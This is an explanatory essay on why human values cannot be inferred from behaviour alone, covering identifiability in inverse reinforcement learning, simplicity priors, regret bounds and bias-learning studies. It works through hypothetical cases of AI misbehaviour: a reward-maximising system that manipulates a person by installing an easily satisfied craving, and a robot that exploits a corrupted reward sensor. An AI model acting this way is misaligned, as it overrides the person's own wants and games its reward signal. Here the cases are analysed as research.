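Even if we knew that Ines planned perfectly, her behaviour would not fully determine her reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate a harmless ambiguity from one that matters. The harmless one arises because adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the best policy. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a price in dollars describes the same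 cost as a price in cents.

The ambiguity that matters arises because we have seen the person in too few environments. If a perfect planner takes the 28-minute motorway over the 20-minute back road, she must value the straight road at eight points or more, but we can't tell how much more. If we vary the roadworks and she stays on the motorway when it takes 29 minutes but leaves when it takes 31, she values the straight road at between nine and eleven points. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment on a fixed set of situations and actions needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything about the rewards except their units.

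A subtler version appears when actions have later consequences. Ines might enjoy reaching the motorway junction, or she might enjoy the office that the junction leads to. As long as the junction always leads to the office, the two reward functions can produce the same behaviour. They come apart when somebody closes the road beyond the junction. Rawat and Rust give the general form, known as *reward shaping*:

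new reward = old reward + β · (expected h of the next situation) − h of the present situation

Here h is any function that gives each situation a number, and β is the discount factor, the weight on the next period relative to this one. Each situation's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so these terms cancel over time and the policy stays the same. If the environment changes so that actions lead somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel and the two reward functions can predict different behaviour.

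Random errors do not prevent us from inferring someone's values if we know what form the errors take. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a form of noisy rationality and show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. Errors can even help, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows by comparing two assumptions about someone who is still learning what to do. If we assume only that her average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, we can in general recover at most her favourite action in each situation. If we assume noisy rationality, we can estimate the whole reward function, because how often she makes each inferior choice shows how much worse she thinks it is.

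Behaviour can also leave a person's beliefs undetermined. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that knows how well two treatments work for its usual patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs fit all its past behaviour equally well. One implies that the first treatment will succeed in 20 per cent of these new cases and the second in 80 per cent. The other implies 80 and 40 per cent. An observer who knows that the system maximises success still cannot predict which treatment it will choose, although watching it treat such patients would show this.

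In all these cases, somebody specifies in advance how the agent plans. Each new environment then rules out some reward functions, because that planner would have produced different behaviour from them. Armstrong and Mindermann add an ambiguity that arises when we do not know the planner. New environments do not remove it, because they only add situations to the policy, and the theorem already covers the whole policy. If we add fog as a third situation for Ines, she has eight possible policies and there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 planners. For each reward function, 64 of those planners produce her actual policy. The chance of seeing her behaviour falls from one in four to one in eight, but it is still the same under every reward function.

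*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) works out how much such a tie limits a method's accuracy. Suppose two worlds produce the same record of a person's behaviour, but a different action would be best for her in each. A method that sees only the record must recommend each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two right answers add up to at most one, so in at least one of the worlds the method is right at most half the time. A longer record of the same kind does not help. The paper adds that this does not make learning preferences impossible, and a well-chosen question would often break the tie. A question would not break it for Ines, because her policy already includes her answers. If she says that she takes the motorway only from habit, her answer is sincere under one planner, but under another she would say the same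 thing whatever she wanted.

### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI system that cannot learn what somebody wants might still hope to play safe. *Regret* measures how far it falls short. It is the reward that the system would have earned with full knowledge of the person's reward function, minus the reward it did earn. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on playing safe, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to human values:

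worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose an app chooses Ines's road on ten mornings. One reward function gives a point for each morning on the back road and nothing for the motorway, and its mirror image does the reverse. The app's scores under the two always add up to ten, so at least one is five or less. An app that knew the right reward function would have scored ten, so the worst-case regret is at least five. Committing to one road is the worst policy because it risks a regret of ten. Alternating between the roads guarantees a regret of exactly five, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a similar case with two states to show that no policy does better.

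Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a robot's reward signal can be faulty. In their example, a house robot receives the maximum reward signal for standing in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If any signal could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot rule out that the shower really is good and that the signal for baking cakes is the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similarly faulty signal, a distorted version of what a perfect planner would do.

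The bound limits what a system can guarantee and does not predict that it will lose half of what it could have earned. A system that happens to guess right loses nothing. Policies also differ in their worst-case regret, which is half as large for alternating as for committing. A system that infers one reward function and maximises it has committed, so it loses everything if the true reward function is the mirror image. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal rather than half.

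The bound also depends on treating every reward function as possible, including reversed versions of sensible ones. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because allowing every possible distortion removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. They get better guarantees by assuming that the signal is reliable in certain situations and wrong in only a limited number of others.

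The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned the theorem's practical importance on similar grounds. *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* recounts his example, a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and accepts his point that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. This hypothesis deserves little weight, but the moves of the game do not refute it. We dismiss it because we assume that a grandmaster at an important match wants to win and is good at getting what he wants. For chess, that assumption is easy to make and almost certainly true. It is harder to decide whether habit or taste explains what someone does on the way to work, because both explanations are believable.

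### One program, three readings

Most of the planners in these counts are strange. Armstrong also gives an example, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, where all the readings are natural. A simple program called H can press two buttons, B0 and B1. It starts by pressing B0 on every turn. An outsider can press a third button, X, which makes H switch to the other button, and pressing X again makes it switch back. That is the whole program, so there is nothing further to observe. Here is what H might want, with its score over ten turns:

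| Reading | H's reward | Effect of X | Score if nobody presses X | Score if somebody presses X at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | One point per press of B0 | Like coercive brain surgery | 10 | 0 |
| Released | One point per press of B1 | Like freedom from annoying social obligations | 0 | 10 |
| Rational throughout | One point per press of whichever button X has selected | Changes which button gives pleasure | 10 | 10 |

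Someone who wants to help H should leave X alone under the first reading and press it immediately under the second. Under the third, pressing X makes no difference.

One commenter answered that H has no values, so the question does not apply to it. Nor does it apply to a pen, which leaves marks on paper until somebody presses a button to retract the tip. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially ones we have not examined much, behave like H, because considerations of doubtful relevance can sway them. The commenter still seems right about H. It does not predict or compare the results of its actions, so there may be no fact about what it wants for the three readings to get wrong. People do predict and compare, and a brain contains far more structure than this program. The example shows that we can know a mechanism completely without finding a reward function, but it does not show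 that this would happen with a human mechanism.

Another commenter suggested that a weak assumption, that real agents learn, might separate the readings. For example, a small child might repeatedly choose between a cupcake and a cricket. At first she puts the cricket in her mouth and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. It is sensible to infer that she prefers the cupcake, but the inference depends on assuming that her planner, like other people's, tends to improve with practice.

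### Manipulation as high regret

For a human, button X might be an advertisement, a drug or brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann use decompositions to say when such an influence *overrides* what a person wants. They add a second version of every situation, in which an AI system has altered the person so that she acts to maximise a reward function the system chose. Her policy covers both versions, so it includes what she would do after the alteration.

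Three decompositions fit this enlarged policy. She may be rational both before and after the system alters her, with the alteration changing what she wants. Her wants may change and her rationality may fail, but in a way that happens to produce exactly what the new wants require. Or her wants may stay the same, and she stops acting on them after the alteration. Only the third decomposition describes manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that, given a decomposition, an action overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret by that function. A manipulative advertisement makes her buy things that score badly by her reward function, while an informative one helps her get what she already wanted.

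They also show why a system might override people without any design to harm them. Suppose Ines can earn at most one point a day, and the best she can do over 100 days is 40 points. A system is 99 per cent sure of her reward function. It gives the remaining 1 per cent to the hypothesis that whatever she pursues after an alteration is what she truly wants. It could install a craving to tap the steering wheel, which she can satisfy perfectly every day and which costs her only half a point by her original reward function. The expected total is then

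0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 39.5 = 40.105

This is more than 40, so a system that maximises expected reward installs the craving. The system gains because it can choose a want that is very easy to satisfy. If Ines plans badly, the system has another reason to interfere, since it could turn her into a perfect maximiser of her original reward function.

The definition has trouble with that last case. If Ines really wants speed, a device that forced her onto the back road every day would leave her with no regret, so it would not count as overriding her. Leaving her alone would cause some regret, and would count as overriding her if the regret were high enough. Most people would say the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition has no natural zero point and does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. It also presupposes a way to separate her values from her rationality,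 which behaviour does not supply. Even brain surgery produces no regret under a decomposition in which it changes what she wants and she remains rational.

### Is this Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of a problem that philosophers trace to David Hume. On the usual reading, Hume held that statements about what *is* the case cannot alone imply a statement about what *ought* to be. Behaviour corresponds to "is" here, and the reward function to "ought". The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, which describes a research grant to Owain Evans, uses the same contrast in its subtitle and gives the example of people who plan worse routes than Google Maps does.

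The comparison with Hume's principle holds in one respect: inferring wants from behaviour requires a further premise, which more observation of the same kind will not provide. But Hume's principle concerns a different step, from what people want to what anyone should do. "Ines wants a short drive" looks like an ordinary fact about Ines. It may explain why she is annoyed in traffic, but it does not imply that anyone ought to shorten her drive. Similarly, an observer could correctly infer that a cruel person's reward function favours cruelty without approving of it.

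The theorem also covers only facts about what a person does, whereas Hume's principle covers facts of every kind. Bellot and colleagues found that behaviour can fail to determine a person's beliefs too, and nobody concludes that beliefs are not facts. If wanting is a state of the brain, evidence from inside the brain might establish what a person wants where behaviour alone cannot.

The comparison works better if the reward function is the standard by which we call some of Ines's choices mistakes, rather than what drives her. Armstrong and Mindermann often seem to mean this, since they count a decomposition as reasonable when it agrees with human judgements about rationality. The claim that she *should* have taken the back road, given what she cares about, is about good reasoning, and a brain scan might not settle it. Under the factual reading of "wants", however, this is the familiar problem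 of several theories fitting the same data, which scientists usually handle by choosing the simplest theory.

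## Why choosing the simplest explanation does not settle it

*Occam's razor*, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, does not settle what Ines wants. Armstrong and Mindermann applied a mathematical version of the razor to cases like hers. They proved that explanations that seem contrived, such as a planner that puts her on the motorway whatever she wants, are almost as simple as any explanation can be, even though a wish for a short drive combined with an old habit seems more natural. They also proved that a person's values are about as simple as the exact opposite of those values.

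### Complexity as the length of a program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million nines has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A million digits from a fair lottery machine almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

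A *simplicity prior* turns complexity into a probability that we assign before looking at any evidence:

weight = 2^−K

Each extra bit halves a theory's prior weight, so a theory that takes ten more bits to write starts out about a thousand times less likely. For a decomposition into a planner p and a reward function R, K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Watching Ines never changes the relative odds of the planner-reward pairs that yield her policy, so those odds depend only on the prior.

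### Three degenerate decompositions

Ines takes the motorway on ordinary mornings and the back road during roadworks. These three pairs all reproduce that policy:

| Planner | Reward on ordinary mornings: motorway / back road | Reward during roadworks: motorway / back road | What this implies about Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
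| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | She always does what she least wants |

The indifferent planner contains Ines's whole policy, and the reward function paired with it is empty. The greedy planner contains nothing specific to her, because her whole policy is in the reward function, which gives one point for whatever she does in a situation and nothing for anything else. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both parts negated. An assistant that believed the indifferent account would have no reason to do anything for her. One that believed the greedy account would help her carry on exactly as before, and one that believed the anti-greedy account would try to stop everything she does.

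The proof that all three are close to the shortest possible explanation takes three steps:

1. Take any planner and reward function that yield her policy π. A short instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", recovers π from them. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of that instruction.
2. Another short program turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair it says "ignore the input, return π" and attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy pair it says "return 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise" and attaches a loop that finds the largest number. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs more. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.
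3. Putting these together, K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b. This holds for every pair that fits her behaviour, including the shortest one.

The lengths a and b do not depend on Ines. They would stay the same even if her policy took a billion bits to describe, so studying a more complicated person, or the same person in more detail, does not create a gap.

The result about opposite values uses the same trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Feeding it the negated reward function cancels the two flips:

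(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So if some sensible pair explains Ines, another pair with all her wants reversed explains her equally well. Because a program can turn either pair into the other by adding two minus signs, their complexities differ by at most a small constant.

To illustrate the effect on the odds, suppose the shortest program for Ines's policy takes 1,000 bits, and the sensible account is that she wants speed but has a motorway habit.

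| Decomposition | Length in bits | Weight relative to the sensible account |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, no wants | 1,010 | About 1,000 trillion |
| Greedy planner, wants to do what she does | 1,020 | About 1 trillion |
| Anti-greedy planner, reverse of the greedy account | 1,021 | About 0.5 trillion |
| Habit planner, wants speed | 1,060 | 1 |
| Reversed habit planner, wants slowness | 1,061 | 0.5 |

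If these were the only five candidates, we would be 99.85 per cent sure that Ines wants nothing. Removing the three degenerate pairs would not help much, because the indifferent planner works with every reward function. If a wish for long drives takes 20 bits to write down, that wish and the indifferent planner together take 1,030 bits, so this pair is still a billion times more likely than the sensible account.

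### The conjecture about sensible explanations

Nothing in the proof supports the figure of 1,060 bits for the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this account is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this informally, because formally defining a reasonable decomposition would probably already solve the problem.

Their main argument is that describing biases takes a lot of detail. A sensible decomposition has to specify how strongly a shopper anchors on irrelevant numbers, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One could use such a decomposition to calculate how far she falls short of her own best in every situation, so the program must contain the information that determines those amounts. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, since Ines never falls short under the indifferent and greedy accounts and always falls short by the maximum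 under the anti-greedy one.

They also argue that the behaviour does not contain this detail, because people looking at the same behaviour divide it up differently. They cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans tended to explain actions by the person's character, while Indians tended to explain the same actions by the circumstances. Even one person's account of their own values changes with the order of the questions. A decomposition therefore reflects the person who made it as well as the person it describes. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a short recipe for deriving values from behaviour, without finding one.

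The blog post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* puts a number on the missing information in a small case. A person bids for chocolate at an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that it is best to bid what the chocolate is really worth to her. Before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0 at random, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). She bids as follows:

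| Number mentioned | Milk, "sweet" | Dark, "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

Her bids move ten euros towards the number she has just heard. That could be anchoring, or she could enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has heard. She also bids ten euros more for milk chocolate than for dark. She may prefer milk, or she may prefer dark by ten euros, with the pleasant word "sweet" adding ten to her bid for milk and the unpleasant word "sour" taking ten off her bid for dark. The effect of the words could be a bias or a real difference in how much she enjoys the chocolate. Two explanations of the first pattern and three of the second make six decompositions of the same policy. Choosing the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain.

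Critics object to this step from "more information" to "more complex". They point out that every way of producing a policy contains more information than the policy itself, because many different ways could produce the same policy. So neither the chocolate example nor the detail of human biases shows that the sensible account is longer than its rivals. Human behaviour may be so intricate that even the shortest program for it has to be intricate, and that program may work by running the person's real planner on their real reward function.

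If that were true of Ines, the order of the table would change. Her policy's 1,000 bits might consist of a 990-bit sensible pair and a 10-bit instruction to run it. The indifferent pair, at 1,010 bits, would then contain the sensible pair plus extra code. The sensible pair would be 20 bits shorter, which would favor it by about a million to one. The proof allows this, because it only shows that the degenerate pairs are within a constant of the shortest.

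Armstrong answered with a comparison to compressed files. Two zip files unpack into the same photograph, but one also unpacks into a second, complicated picture. That file has to be larger unless the second picture can be worked out easily from the photograph. The photograph stands for the policy, and the second picture stands for a full record of the person's biases. Armstrong granted that a short program might compute the biases from the policy, but said that nobody had found one, which was some evidence that none exists. The critics replied that this assumes what is in dispute.

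The conjecture seems likely to be true because a brain that evolved piecemeal probably doesn't divide neatly into one part that holds what the person wants and another that pursues it. The critics' alternative requires that division, and also requires that nothing simpler produce the same behaviour. The shortest description of an evolved brain might have dozens of interacting parts, and somebody would then have to decide which of them count as wants. Critics of the proof have conceded that this could happen.

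If the conjecture is false, Ines's values still have a reversed twin. In the revised numbers, the sensible pair takes 990 bits and its negation about 991. For many theories, the reversed version is longer because it adds two needless minus signs, which a search for the shortest program would drop. But it isn't always clear which version has the extra signs. In the habit account, Ines *loses* a point a minute, and her planner stays on the motorway unless it scores more than 20 points *worse*. In the reversed account, she *gains* a point a minute, and her planner stays unless the motorway scores more than 20 points *better*. "Minutes" is a shorter formula than "minus minutes", so the reversed account could well be the shorter of the two. If it is, an app that chose the shortest account would look for the longest route.

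### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions, much as a planner acts on a reward function. Critics have used this parallel to challenge the argument that simplicity cannot separate values from irrationality. A degenerate physics could start from an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Another could put all of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both can be built from the shortest description of history, so both are nearly as simple as the true physics. Yet hardly anyone concludes that Occam's razor is useless in physics, so the critics infer that something must be wrong with the argument about values.

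*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that this kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. If two theories make the same predictions about everything, no evidence will ever change their relative probability, but we get the same answers from either one. The choice does matter for preferences, because two accounts of Ines that predict the same driving call for different advice.

That reply overlooks that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, so a degenerate theory can do damage in physics too. Critics give the example of asking whether any missiles would have flown if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Under a theory whose only law is a list of events, changing the starting conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been safe.

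The parallel fails for a better reason, which is that we cannot test a planner on new inputs as we can a law of nature. A law takes the state of the world at one moment and gives its state at the next, so every moment of an experiment tests it on a new input. A planner takes a whole reward function and gives a whole policy, and we have only seen Ines's planner work on one reward function, which we never see directly. A physicist who doubts a law can test it under different conditions, but nobody can keep Ines's planner fixed, give her different wants and see what she does.

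### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. In a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of Ines, that account is the simplest. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but this amount can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore applies to languages that can express the steps of the proof briefly. Those steps are elementary operations, such as applying a function, finding a maximum and putting in a minus sign, and each takes only a line or two in ordinary programming languages. What makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question.

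One could try choosing a language in which human motives have short descriptions. People already seem to think in something like this language. An angry god once seemed to many people a simpler explanation of lightning than equations about electric fields, although a god with human emotions is far harder to program. Anger feels simple because human brains can already represent it. In the same way, "she wants to get there fast but is stuck in a habit" feels simple to anyone who has wants and habits.

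The chocolate auction shows how easily we rely on this intuition without noticing. Suppose the bidder can choose the number that the announcer mentions. If she enjoys naming prices near that number, she should ask for 0, because she can then bid low and enjoy it. If she knows that numbers bias her, she might ask for the price she would have bid anyway. If she does, explaining her behavior by enjoyment requires adding that she also likes hearing her own valuation read out, and most of us would call that cheating. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* argues that it seems like cheating only because we assume that people want money, are fairly good at getting it and can notice their own biases. The post also claims that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation of such data, which is stronger than anything Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

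People largely agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. A designer who built those assumptions into a programming language would get sensible answers from Occam's razor, but the answers would come from the assumptions rather than from simplicity.

### Counting running time

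Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which gives it some strange favourites. A program that simulated a whole simple universe until some creature in it happened to write down Ines's policy could be very short, and it would run for longer than anyone could wait. A measure that charges for time seems better suited to minds that have to decide before the lights change. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two, one of which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

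Kt(p, R) = length of p + length of R + log(running time)

The other adds the running time itself. Neither helps against the indifferent planner, which runs the policy and so takes no longer than the policy.

The greedy pair looks more vulnerable. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to check every available action, and each check runs Ines's whole policy to see whether the action matches. Two roads double the running time, and a thousand possible actions multiply it by a thousand. Under the logarithmic measure, this adds only one bit in the first case and about ten in the second. Under the other measure, the increase could be enormous, but Armstrong and Mindermann found a way around it. If the planner can read the reward function's source code, it can recognise the pattern "return 1 if the action matches π", extract π and run it once. The greedy pair is then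 almost as fast as the policy.

### Restricting the planner or the reward function

People who hear about these results often suggest limiting the complexity of one half of the pair. Limiting the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent planner, whose reward function is as simple as possible. Limiting the planner's complexity still allows the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but permits hybrids. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function on ordinary mornings and be greedy during roadworks, so that the planner and the reward function each contain half of Ines's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible pair is simpler than such a hybrid, and they note that most of these proposals are motivated by a wish to escape the theorem, not by a theory of minds.

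A more principled suggestion is that, to fit the evidence, a decomposition must make people's statements about their own wants and mistakes true, not merely predict that people will make them. For example, somebody on the sofa may say that she would be exercising if she were more rational, and nearly everybody would deny that they want nothing. The indifferent account of Ines then fails, because she says that she wants things and the account implies that she does not.

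Relying on what people say they want would work well if people always knew and told the truth about themselves. Armstrong replied that statements are also behaviour, so an observer must first assume something about when to believe them. A rule such as "believe what people say about their wants unless they have a motive to lie" is a normative assumption. It may be a good one, and it does far more to exclude the degenerate accounts than simplicity does.

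### Requiring people to be good at getting what they want

Another proposed repair demands that the planner be effective, meaning that the person does much better by her own reward function than she would by acting at random. With a simple reward function and an effective planner, the worst absurdities disappear. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed the idea furthest. Her measure asks what share of all possible policies would score at least as well as the person's actual policy, and combines the answer with a penalty for complicated reward functions:

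success = −log₂(share of policies that score at least as well)

total = success − K(R)

Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains the penalty with a basket of fruit and vegetables from which Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. A wish for exactly those four items in that order fits her choices perfectly, but a wish for red things fits them just as well and is shorter to state.

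We can apply the measure to Ines, again with invented numbers. Suppose we observe all her driving for years and find that she takes the fastest route, except that she stays on a straight road when doing so adds only a few minutes. A wish for speed takes 20 bits to write, a liking for straight roads takes 15 more, and the instruction "pick the best option" takes 5. The policy of always driving the fastest route therefore takes 25 bits, and Ines's policy takes 40. When we compute the share of policies, we give each one a weight of 2^−K, so simpler policies count for more.

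| What Ines might want | Success | Cost of the reward function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Speed and straight roads | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| To do whatever she does | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Slowness | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The measure can separate explanations that simplicity alone could not. The explanation that she wants nothing scores zero, because every policy would then be as good as hers. The explanation that she wants to do whatever she does scores high, but its reward function has to contain her entire policy, and that added complexity outweighs the score. Most importantly, the measure distinguishes her values from their opposite. Almost any policy would satisfy a wish for slowness better than hers does, so that wish loses to a wish for speed by 25 bits, or more than thirty million to one.

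This measure gives the two original explanations of Ines's driving the same score. Adding straight roads to the reward function takes 15 bits and raises success by 15 bits, because her driving then counts as perfect instead of slightly flawed. Any regular bias can be redescribed as a want in this way, using about as many bits as it takes to state the regularity. Soto's summary expresses the hope that a person's values will be simpler than a version that includes their shortcomings, since shortcomings do not correspond to anything in the physical world. The measure does not support that hope for a habit as regular as Ines's.

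The result also depends on how we weight the rival policies. If we drew them by flipping a coin in every situation, they would have almost no chance of matching a long and regular record of driving. The reward for doing whatever Ines does would then have a success far greater than its length in bits, and the degenerate account would return. Weighting by simplicity prevents this, but a comment on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of her research programme, describes another difficulty. Programs that search explicitly for the best option are short, so some highly goal-directed programs may get low scores. In the table, no reward function's success can exceed its length by more than 5 bits, because "pick the best option" is only 5 bits long. Kosoy's fuller version also counts computing time and memory. A policy that takes a lot of computation to find, such as good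 chess, can then have a success far greater than the length of its goal. Choosing between two roads takes hardly any computation, so this refinement would not do much to break the tie over Ines.

Later formal work has moved from complexity towards prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. This measure is useful for asking whether a program has goals at all, but it will tend to count every predictable mistake as part of the goal. Applied to Ines's values, it would favour the straight-road account, because a liking for straight roads predicts what she does on the mornings when a wish for speed does not.

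### How many assumptions would be enough?

All these repairs add something to simplicity, and some of the people who proposed them concluded that the problem was smaller than it looked. One of them described picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. That choice counts against the idea that he always does what he least wants. Many such examples of what people did, and what they could have done but didn't, might narrow the possible reward functions to a few harmless ones.

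Rohin Shah agreed that adding assumptions gives better results, but he thought the hard part was knowing that the assumptions are always correct and when there are enough of them. Even the modest assumption that people do better than chance by their own values could lead to a wrong inference. If human activity were making some disaster more likely through effects that nobody yet understands, a system that relied on this assumption might infer that people wanted the disaster.

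Armstrong replied that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but others almost as degenerate then take their place, and excluding those takes more bits. By the time only the sensible account is left, he argued, the designer has in effect written it out by hand. In the first set of invented numbers, the sensible account was 50 bits longer than the indifferent one. An assumption that rules out half of the remaining probability provides one bit, so it would take about fifty such assumptions just to make the two accounts equally probable.

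Fifty yes-or-no assumptions need not be made one at a time. For a system that has read and understood the psychology, the single assumption that people are roughly as psychologists describe them supplies far more than fifty bits of information. It would also bring in any mistakes the psychologists have made.

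## Assumptions that allow values and biases to be inferred together

A programmer who wants to infer values from behaviour can write particular human mistakes into the planner by hand. This requires many assumptions about psychology and works only if they are right. Other approaches assume less. A program can learn the mistakes from examples, use the way a person's values fit together, or rely on what people themselves call a mistake.

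### Writing the biases down

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled two kinds of mistake: false belief and hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that makes Ines plan to wait for $60 and then take $50 on the day. Their program considers many possible people who differ in how much they like each restaurant in a small town, which restaurants they think are open, how steeply they discount and how often they act at random. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably walked the observed route.

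In one example, Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was nearer to her starting point, so the route is a poor one whether she prefers donuts or the café. Discounting can explain it. With invented numbers, suppose that the café is worth 28 to her and a donut 10, and that she divides each by one plus the number of steps to get there:

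| Where Alice is | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 | 28 / 7 = 4.0 |
| At the door of the second shop | – | 10 / 1 = 10.0 | 28 / 3 = 9.3 |

Alice sets out for the café because it scores highest, but gives in at the donut shop's door because the donut now scores higher. Economists call her *naive* because she did not foresee this. A *sophisticated* person would foresee it and take a longer route. If the detour took nine steps, the café would still score 2.8, more than the nearer donut shop. If temptation is the right explanation, Alice's route and these distances imply that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her, so a single walk can reveal a good deal about what she likes.

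Evans and colleagues also tested their program on three walks, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. A model without discounting infers that the walker likes donuts and treats the café visit as a random error. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 people who saw the same walks agreed. Both figures are close to 50 per cent, and the survey figure has a margin of error of seven points, so this is only weak evidence that the program captures how people reason. A clearer result came from 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the odd routes.

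In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a program that infers goals while allowing for other mistakes, including planning only a few steps ahead and slipping while carrying out a plan. Eighteen people watched videos of a figure in a maze going after one of three gems, some behind locked doors. In one video, the figure used its key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, so it could no longer reach that gem. Both the people and the program identified the red gem as its goal as soon as it opened the door. A noisy-rationality model's guess shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one the figure could still reach. Over all 16 videos, the program's guesses correlated at 0.87 with the average human guess.

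Both studies used human opinion as the standard of success. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard is a priority, because a program that matches people's guesses will also match their errors. Such a program also cannot discover a bias that nobody wrote into it.

### Learning the biases from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead. They knew that this was impossible without assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the reversed twin, who pursues the opposite reward function as badly as possible in every task. They therefore also assumed either that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

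Observing Ines when we know what she wants could help us tell habit from preference. Suppose a friend offers her $1,000 to reach the office within 25 minutes, so that for one morning we can be fairly sure she wants speed. If she still takes the motorway, her planner is faulty, and habit probably explains her other mornings too. If she takes the back road, she can plan a fast route, and a liking for straight roads becomes a more likely explanation for her usual choice. But this second conclusion fails if the prize made her reconsider a route she normally takes without thinking. Assuming that she plans the same way in both situations rules out that possibility without any evidence.

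In Shah and colleagues' work, the planner is a network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a probability for each move. Training can adjust either the planner or the rewards, with the other held fixed, until the moves match a person's. Simulated walkers stood in for people, on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly, some discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Each kind was simulated with and without random noise, for a total of twelve.

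One method learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another had no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 examples. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the rewards it had inferred:

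| Method | Share of the available reward, averaged over the twelve kinds of walker |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

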